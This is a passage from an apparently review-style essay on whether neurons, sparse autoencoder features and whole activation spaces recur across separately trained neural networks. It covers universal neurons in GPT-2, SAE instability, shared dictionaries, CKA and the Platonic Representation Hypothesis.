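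Wang and colleagues used neurons as a comparison. Matching Pythia's neurons to Mamba's gave almost no sign of similarity, so the search doesn't automatically produce high correlations. But neurons are active much more often than SAE features, so they are an imperfect baseline for rare features.

Shuffling also can't reveal matches that arise only because both models process the same text. A network with random weights is a better control for this because it has learned nothing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained several SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights and found that few features recurred across them, unlike in the trained model. Automatically generated explanations of the random model's features could still score well, so a plausible description can't replace a control.

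Filtering can raise the scores as well. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs whose most activating tokens had a word in common. This removes bad pairs, but the resulting scores describe only the features that passed the filter.

### When the same feature fails to match

Correlation is also biased towards simple features. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly features for single tokens, such as a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. Pairs for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two features responded to the same theme but more strongly to different examples of it. Counting only correlations above 0.8 would therefore make models appear to share simple features but not complex ones, even if both models have features for the same themes.

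Variation between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network is a more serious problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random initial weights differed. Each SAE feature has one set of weights that determines when it fires and another that gives its direction. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one-to-one twice, once by each set of weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

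By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features, the share was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. More training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. The choice of matching rule made little difference, because the vast majority of features had the same partner under both rules.

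Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner had a cosine similarity to it of just 0.10 and seemed to respond to short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

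If researchers trained one such SAE on each of two identical networks, the networks would appear to share only 42 percent of their features. A result of 40 percent for two different networks would therefore be close to the highest the method could show. Wang and colleagues measured this limit. The average best correlation was 0.81 for two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, 0.76 for Pythia models with different seeds, and 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect correlation of 1 therefore came from the SAEs, and relatively little came from the change of architecture.

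### Can better autoencoders restore consistency?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the instability is largely avoidable. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on another part of Pythia-160M and matched their features one-to-one. For TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each input, the average cosine similarity was 0.80. It ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

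These results conflict less than they seem to, because an average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of the features match. If 60 percent of pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.5, the average is 0.80 but only 60 percent pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, compared only the directions, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Still, 83 percent of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model judged the explanations of these pairs to be much more alike than those of pairs with low cosines. Their SAEs were probably more consistent than those of Paulo and Belrose.

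They support their case with a theorem that enough data determines an SAE's dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries, if every activation vector is a sum of exactly k features, no two such sums give the same vector, and the SAE reconstructs the data perfectly. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency for language models. In artificial data with 80 true features, an SAE with 160 entries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two such SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare entries, each SAE can learn different approximations of the same feature, so disagreement between SAEs doesn't prove that either has missed the true features.

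Studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs, which penalise feature strength, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues also found standard SAEs more consistent. In their tests on GPT-2, about 81 percent of a standard SAE's features recurred in nearly every run, compared with 52 percent for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. However, the standard SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE explained 89 percent. Part of the disagreement may come from features that rarely fire. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many of these, which lowered its average consistency.

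Gerasimov and colleagues also give the best explanation of why features vary. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another run. About 10 percent of features reappeared in at most one run in 20. With ten times as much training data, this share levelled off at around 8 percent, so more training alone is unlikely to eliminate unstable features. But the unstable features of one SAE spanned much the same subspace as those of another.

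They reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Any direction in a plane can be written as a combination of two others, so an SAE can represent those 20 features in many ways. They reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. Li and colleagues had described the same situation for neurons in 2015, with networks sharing subspaces but using different axes within them. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

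Other methods are designed to improve stability. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher agreement between seeds for both standard and TopK SAEs after removing some of the freedom that lets different weights describe the same dictionary. It also attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs, a competing design, to the compared SAEs having started from the same weights. A method can look stable simply because researchers never varied the random choices. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a study that matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 models, because all of its SAEs were initialised with a single seed.

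### What does a causal test add?

Universality looks stronger than it is when researchers match each feature to its best partner, use inputs that don't separate similar features, search widely without a null baseline, or train SAEs with the same seed. It looks weaker than it is when they require one-to-one matches between networks that divide the same information differently, set high thresholds for complex features, or use unstable SAEs. Joint dictionaries can bias the result in either direction. Because researchers don't know how far these errors cancel out, the percentage of matched features alone is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what two networks share. It is informative when researchers also report the score of a shuffled baseline and the agreement between two SAEs trained on the same network.

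Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that both networks use the feature. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can correlate perfectly with an important feature in another network. To rule this out, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect. For SAE features, Barez and colleagues recommend checking that deleting the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, that activating it produces the concept, and that neither change affects unrelated concepts.

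Researchers can test a pair of features causally by making the same change in both networks and comparing the effects. If they delete the fur detector from one classifier and the dog detector from another, both classifiers may become less confident that a picture shows a dog. On a picture of a fur coat, only deleting the fur detector should affect the output. So a causal test still needs inputs on which the two features differ. It can also miss a real match if one network has a backup for the deleted feature and the other doesn't.

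Causal tests also show which mismatches matter. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted either stable or unstable features from an SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Deleting unstable features harmed the predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Counting all features equally therefore understates how much the SAEs agree on the features that matter for GPT-2's predictions.

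Some causal properties are reproducible even when individual features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several small networks that solve physics equations, and matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. But a measure of how localised the features' causal effects are remained stable across networks with different seeds. This measure describes the whole dictionary, so researchers can compare it between networks without matching individual features.

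## Which neurons and features recur in separately trained models?

When researchers train the same language model from several seeds, only a few percent of its neurons have a close counterpart in the other runs. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recur far more often, even between models with different architectures. Part of this difference comes from how researchers measured neurons and features, but most of it seems to be real.

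### Curve detectors in four image classifiers

The best-known examples come from vision, where Olah and colleagues reported low-level features called curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond to a boundary between fine detail and smooth texture, and also come in several orientations. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

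The group tested whether the InceptionV1 neurons really detect curves. Images generated to excite one of these neurons showed curves. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. The incoming weights assemble each curve from shorter curves and lines in the previous layer, and later neurons use the detected curves to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and this detector behaved much like the original.

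For the other three networks, the essay only presents neurons that appear to be the same detectors, without correlations or counts. This is good evidence that the two features recur across architectures, but it doesn't show what share of a network's features recur.

Any such count would have to account for orientation. If one network has eight curve detectors spaced 45 degrees apart, starting at 0, and another has eight with the same spacing, starting at 22.5, both networks detect curves in every direction, but no detector in one has an exact counterpart in the other. One-to-one matching would find eight poorly matched pairs and might count none of them.

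### Neurons in models with different seeds

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of neurons in language models. The researchers compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed, and did the same for GPT-2 Small. They chose this as the most favourable case, since models with different designs or data should have even less in common.

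Gurnee and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models and averaged the four values. For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons and repeated the search. The mixtures contain roughly the same information as the layer, but along arbitrary axes. The excess correlation, which is the average minus the baseline, measures how much better a neuron matches other neurons than it matches arbitrary directions. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.55, so it is universal.

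In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) counted as universal, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small.

A neuron's best correlation was usually similar in all four comparison models. Among universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four values differed by 0.105 on average. So most universal neurons develop in nearly every run, rather than a different set appearing in each pair of models.

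*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) later followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. It used 5 million tokens and compared the first model with each of the others separately instead of averaging. The table gives the percentage of neurons that qualified.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
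| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of neurons that count as universal depends much more on the threshold than on the amount of training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share almost five times as large, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines where to set it. But the neurons that qualify are fairly stable from one checkpoint to the next. More than 80 percent of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the following one, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were.

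Nandan and colleagues also tested how deleting neurons affects the models' predictions. Deleting all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while deleting all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 Small can do without about 94 percent of the neurons in its MLP layers, which would be very surprising and needs independent confirmation. Deleting universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so the result may mainly reflect how much the model depends on that layer.

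### What the recurring neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues could interpret most of the universal neurons. The most common type fires on one particular word or part of a word and occurs mainly in the first two layers. A subtype, found for 18 of the 26 letters, responds to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for instance when it contains a comma, or to a token's position in the text. Some respond to grammar, such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and others to topics, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada.

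In later layers, it is more informative to look at how a neuron affects the model's prediction. One neuron, for example, lowers the probability that the next token is a number between 1700 and 2050, usually a year. Neurons that raise the probability of a group of tokens become common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower it outnumber them in the last layers. This order was the same in all five GPT-2 Medium models and much the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The pattern can be compared across models without matching individual neurons.

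The most unusual neuron controls how confident the model is. It has large outgoing weights but hardly changes which tokens the model prefers. Before the model converts its final activations into scores, it divides them by a measure of their overall size. This neuron increases that size, which shrinks all the scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 percent. GPT-2 Medium has a second neuron with the opposite effect, and the researchers found a similar pair in GPT-2 Small.

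Many universal neurons are near-duplicates of one another. For example, GPT-2 Medium has 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. The 1,253 universal neurons therefore correspond to a smaller number of distinct features.

### Features in a transformer and a Mamba model

In an early comparison of SAE features, Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small one-layer language models, matched the features by their activations, and found many that respond to the same things in both models. The result didn't show whether features also recur in deeper networks or across architectures.

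Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. Pythia is a transformer and uses attention to look back at earlier tokens, while Mamba keeps a running summary of them. The two models use the same tokenizer and training dataset, so architecture is the main difference between them.

More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the seed, Wang and colleagues also matched each feature to one in a second Pythia model with a different seed, and subtracted the correlation for that match from the correlation for the Mamba match. The difference was close to zero for over 60 percent of the features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90 percent. Most features that recur when the seed changes therefore also recur when the architecture changes. A third architecture, RWKV, gave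 similar results.

All these models were trained on similar text, so the study can't show whether the results would hold with different data. It also matched each Pythia feature to the most similar Mamba feature, which allows several Pythia features to have the same match. The proportion with a counterpart of their own could therefore be lower than these figures suggest.

### Do matched features have similar relationships?

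Two models could have the same features but arrange them differently. But Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They asked how common such similarities are. They paired SAE features from two models by correlation, then checked whether the paired features' directions are related to each other in similar ways in both models.

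The study compared the models' features using two measures. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear transformations that best align the two models' feature directions, then averages the resulting correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two features within each model, then checks whether the same pairs are close together or far apart in both. SVCCA ignores stretching, so a circle of months in one model could match a flattened oval in the other. RSA would give the oval a lower score because its distances are different.

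The highest scores came from the middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored 0.0004. The features are thus arranged similarly in the two models if we allow for stretching, but the distances between features agree only weakly.

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features for particular concepts. The table gives SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of the first 2B Gemma model with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

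| Concept | Pythia: pairs | Pythia: score | Pythia: shuffled | Gemma: pairs | Gemma: score | Gemma: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
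| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Pairs shuffled within a group score higher when the group is small, because a linear transformation can easily line up a few points. Every group scored significantly above its shuffled pairs except countries in Gemma, where 7 percent of random shuffles scored at least as high. No concept was consistently the most similar, since emotions ranked first in Pythia but people and roles ranked first in Gemma.

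Typically, about 20 percent of the pairs passed the researchers' filters. For Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7 percent did, and their SVCCA score was 0.3. The researchers also used 22,500 tokens to pair 16,384 features in each Gemma model. Many features fire only a few times in so little text, which makes their correlations unreliable.

As a control, Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70M with a copy that had random weights in every layer except the token embeddings. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1 percent of the pairs passed the filters. This suggests that the similarity depends on what the models have learned. But the SAEs for this test were trained on little data, and with SAEs of this quality, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs passed even for trained models. The low similarity scores are therefore better evidence than the small share of pairs that passed.

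### Shared dictionaries for larger models

Recent studies compare models that split text into different tokens, usually by training one dictionary for all the models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 of about 1 billion parameters each. They divided the text into stretches that end at the same point for every model. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features. During half of the training, the four models jointly determine which features are active. For the rest, one randomly selected model determines this alone, so that the dictionary also works with a single model.

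When features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1 percent for four separate SAEs. If the models had few features in common, the shared dictionary should have fit them all much worse. The gap was larger in the models' predictions. When Ognev and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstructions, the predictions deviated from the originals about 20 percent more with the shared dictionary than with separate SAEs.

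The shared features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features from separately trained SAEs matched afterwards. Part of this increase comes from the training objective, which rewards a model's feature strengths for reconstructing the other models' activations. The objective doesn't directly reward features for having the same meaning, yet one description per shared feature fitted the individual models about as well as descriptions of separate SAE features did. The researchers compared only descriptions that passed a test of clarity.

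The method also affects how much the same four models seem to share. An ordinary crosscoder explained only 57 percent of the variance, and 23 percent for Gemma. A researcher using only this method could have concluded that Gemma shares little with the others.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead uses adapters to translate the activations of four language models into a common space, where a single SAE with 32,768 features represents every input with 32 of them. For any two models, the features active on the same input had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number active in either model. About 24 of the 32 features were therefore the same, while two random selections would almost never have any in common. The overlap was equally high for an OLMo model that the SAE had not seen in training. However, the adapters had already aligned the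 models, and the SAE gives similar features to activations that are close together in the common space. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how well activations translate between models than about whether separately trained SAEs would find the same features.

In vision, Thasarathan and colleagues built a universal dictionary in which some features fire in only one of three models, some in two and some in all three. They took the 1,000 features that most often fire together across the models and searched separately trained SAEs for the closest match to each. The average cosine similarity to that match was 0.65 for DinoV2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. SigLIP was trained to match images with text, which Thasarathan and colleagues suggest gave it more concepts of its own, but three models are too few to tell whether the language in its training was the cause.

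### Why do neurons recur less often than features?

In studies of Pythia-160M, only 1.26 percent of neurons qualified as universal, whereas over 30 percent of SAE features had a nearly perfect match in Mamba. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied the neurons, subtracted a baseline and averaged over several models, while Wang and colleagues, who studied the features, did neither. But a feature with a correlation above 0.95 would still exceed a baseline of 0.45 by more than 0.5. The more permissive measure is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, particularly since the SAE features had to match across architectures, while the neurons had to match only across seeds. When Wang and colleagues applied their measure to neurons, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba, though Mamba has no exact equivalent of Pythia's neurons.

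Superposition could produce a gap of this kind. Suppose two networks have the same 6,144 features but only 3,072 neurons each, with each neuron responding to two features. If each network pairs up the features at random, then on average only about 0.5 neurons in the whole layer will have the same two features as a neuron in the other network. Most of the others share one feature with their best partner. If the features are independent and equally strong, this gives a correlation of 0.5, which is too low for an excess above 0.5. Matching the neurons would suggest that the networks have almost nothing in common, while an SAE that separates the features perfectly would find all 6,144 in both.

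The neurons' activation patterns fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, as we would expect if each detects one rare thing. The activations of other neurons usually follow a bell curve, which tends to result from adding up many unrelated signals.

However, a layer with fewer features than neurons could give the same result if it spread each feature over several neurons. The gap is therefore good evidence that shared features often don't line up with individual neurons, but it isn't evidence of superposition in particular.

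The results may also depend on which activations researchers compare. Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the activations that pass from layer to layer, starting with the embedding of the current token. Both models receive the same tokens, so a feature for a single word can match just because both models' activations still encode the current word. Single-token features make up most of the near-perfect matches. In Lan and colleagues' control, the random model kept its trained embeddings but the scores were still low, which suggests that shared tokens are not enough to make whole sets of features similar. But that control didn't include Mamba or measure how many near-perfect matches come from tokens alone. Researchers could settle this by matching neurons and SAE features from the same layer of the same models, with the same baseline, and counting single-token features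 separately.

### Which features fail to match?

The features that match worst are mostly uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the ten texts that activated each feature most had a common theme. Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 usually had none. These features may be noise from training the SAE or the underlying language model, in which case they aren't real differences between the networks. But some unmatched features have a clear meaning. For example, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for US Supreme Court citations in only one of two SAEs trained on the same network.

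Complex features also match less well. GPT-4o rated each feature's complexity, and the more complex ones correlated less with features in Mamba and in the other Pythia model. The trend was weaker between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, so some of the mismatch in complex features seems to come from differences between the networks and not just between the SAEs.

Matches also depend on depth. Lan and colleagues found no significant similarity in the first layer of any model they compared, and lower scores in the late layers than in the middle ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons for single words are common in the first layer. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things, and models can share neurons for the same words without arranging those words in the same way.

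Features for rare words and topics may be the most likely to differ between models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. Predictions matched sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words. During training, the models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again in larger models but never did in smaller ones. The paper didn't examine features, but if two models make different predictions for rare words, something in their computation must differ. SAEs are also least reliable for rare features, so researchers using current methods may miss these differences or mistake them for noise.

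### Consequences for the two versions

Most neurons have no close counterpart in another network, even when only the seed changes, so strong universality would be false if features were the same as neurons. The SAE results are less clear. Wang and colleagues found that changing the model's seed or architecture lowered the average correlation only a little below that between two sets of SAEs on the same model, so most of the mismatch isn't evidence against strong universality. The result doesn't support strong universality either, because the average could be this close even if a minority of features existed in only one network.

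Bereska and Gavves's version, which covers only core features, has better support. Curve detectors, neurons for single letters and features for particular words or punctuation marks recur reliably enough to count as core. These are all fairly simple, and there is weaker evidence for a core of complex features. Lan and colleagues' results give mixed support to Barez and colleagues' strong version, which requires a shared encoding. The paired features line up after stretching, but the distances between features in one model only weakly match those in the other.

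The weak version predicts that a new network's features will mostly come from a limited family. Comparing two models at a time can't test this, but Ognev and colleagues came close to testing it. They froze their trained shared dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. The dictionary reconstructed the new models' activations almost as well as SAEs trained specifically for them, as we would expect if four models were enough to find most of the family. But frequent features account for most of the variance, so a new model could have thousands of rare features of its own without lowering the reconstruction score much. A stricter test would train a separate SAE on the new model and check how many of its features, including the rare ones, are missing from the shared dictionary.

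## Do whole activation spaces converge, even if single features do not?

Two networks could have different features and still arrange their inputs in much the same way, with pictures of dogs close together and far from pictures of cars. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that these arrangements become more alike as models improve, even between vision and language models. Later studies confirm that such models agree in broad outline, but much less on details. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that two networks have the same neurons, because rotating a network's activation space doesn't change the usual measures.

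### How to compare two layers as wholes

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and subtract each neuron's average activation. For every pair of inputs i and j, they then calculate the dot product of the two activation vectors, which is large if the network treats the inputs as similar. If we call it K(i, j) in network A and L(i, j) in network B, the simplest version, linear CKA, is:

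CKA = sum of K(i, j) · L(i, j), divided by √(sum of K(i, j)² · sum of L(i, j)²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the dot products in A are proportional to those in B, and 0 if the two layers have no linear relationship.

Neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input i, researchers find the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and count how many are in both sets:

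overlap = average over all inputs of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the picture contributes 0.4 to the average overlap. Unrelated layers have an average overlap of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B and train only a linear layer between them. If the combined network performs well, a linear layer can convert A's activations into ones that B can use. In a 2015 study described by Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched an ImageNet classifier to one trained on Places365. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

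### What a high score leaves open

A rotation of activation space changes the activations of individual neurons but not the dot products between inputs, so it doesn't affect CKA. Suppose network A has four neurons whose activations before the ReLU, a₁ to a₄, are uncorrelated and equally variable. Network B's neurons compute:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2

b₂ = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)/2

b₃ = (a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)/2

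b₄ = (a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)/2

B's space is a rotated copy of A's, so the two layers pass all three tests. CKA is exactly 1, the neighbour overlap is also 1 because a rotation preserves distances, and a stitching layer can undo the rotation. But no neuron in B matches a neuron in A. The correlation between them is never stronger than 0.5, and the same construction with 1,024 neurons lowers this limit to 1/32, or about 0.03.

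In this example, every direction in A at least has a counterpart in B. Real networks score below 1, so even that isn't guaranteed. CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose two layers share 10 directions with a variance of 100 each, and each layer also has 1,000 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer. Half of each layer's variance is then unrelated to the other layer, but CKA is 100,000/101,000, or 0.99. The unrelated half could contain all the rare features, which seem the most likely to differ between networks. High similarity between activation spaces therefore doesn't establish strong universality of features.

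CKA can also be too low because it is sensitive to duplicate neurons, as *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) points out. Suppose networks A and B have the same 100 unrelated, equally strong features. If A has one neuron for each feature, while B has 100 neurons for the first feature and one for each of the others, their CKA is only 0.20.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues named their hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind our perceptions. They expect models trained on images and models trained on text to converge on the same statistical model of the world, because images and text describe the same world.

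Their first comparison covered 78 vision models with various architectures, datasets and training objectives. Models that performed well on many tasks had more similar activation spaces than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether each picture had the same neighbours in the vision model as its caption had in the language model. Overlap was higher for language models that were better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

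They give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **Many tasks:** Each task rules out activation spaces that can't solve it, so a model that has to solve many tasks has fewer options.
- **Capacity:** If there is a best activation space, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it.
- **Simplicity:** Large networks could fit their data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple solutions, which leaves fewer possibilities.

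These arguments work only if the constraints leave a single best arrangement, and for networks that add modulo 113, they don't. On a circle of frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 112, but on a circle of frequency 2, they are 56 and 57. The two circles are equally simple and solve the task equally well. Images and text have much less symmetry than modular addition, so the arguments are more plausible for them.

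Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. They consider models that learn to tell whether two observations, x and y, occurred close together in time. In the best solution, the dot product of the two activation vectors equals the following quantity, apart from a constant:

log [P(x and y occur together) / (P(x) · P(y))]

If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence of its own, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences. Vision and language models then learn the same dot products between their activations. But dot products determine an activation space only up to a rotation or reflection, so the proof doesn't imply that any neurons match. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) similarly concludes that models that learn from pairs of related inputs have the same activation space up to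 a rotation, if both kinds of data show the same world and the pairs relate the same states of it.

Real data meets these conditions only roughly, because a caption leaves out much of its picture and could describe many others. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", a sentence that a picture can hardly convey.

### How much of the convergence is real?

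In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is that even random activations look related when layers have many neurons and are tested on few inputs. For two layers of pure noise with d neurons each and n inputs, linear CKA, a common similarity score, is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for layers of 8,192.

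The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers between them and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by luck. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that reporting only the highest score hides which layers agree.

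To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues built a null baseline by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture. They repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers on each shuffled dataset and used the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed as the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

So a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. They recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry or the exact distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity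 as limited to neighbour overlap. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so this evidence weakens the case for global convergence but doesn't refute it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA considers all pairs of inputs and depends on exact values, while neighbour overlap considers only close inputs and ignores exact distances. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts how many of the 1,023 links are the same in both trees. After calibration, this score also rose with model size.

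You and colleagues then gave shared links less credit when the models disagreed on their length. When a 10 percent disagreement removed about 60 percent of a link's credit, the tree score fell to 35 percent of its original value and neighbour overlap to 39 percent. So the models agree much more on which inputs are related than on how far apart those inputs are.

However, the shortest tree is a weaker test of global structure than it seems, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of its links. This may partly explain why the tree score and neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

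Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether neighbour overlap among only 1,024 pictures shows more than broad agreement. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are then the closest 1 percent, and some are only loosely related to it because the dataset contains nothing closer. In a larger dataset, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about a car of the same make, so their neighbours would differ even though both matches make sense.

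When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged datasets, so the larger dataset alone doesn't explain the drop. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1 percent of the pictures instead of the ten nearest pictures. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but they argue that fully converged models would agree at every level of detail.

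They also tested 55 language models, including some newer than those Huh and colleagues used. For the newer models, the earlier trend partly held on benchmarks of text prediction and common sense, but not on tests of reasoning and knowledge. More detailed captions raised the similarity between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals that each perceive the world in their own way.

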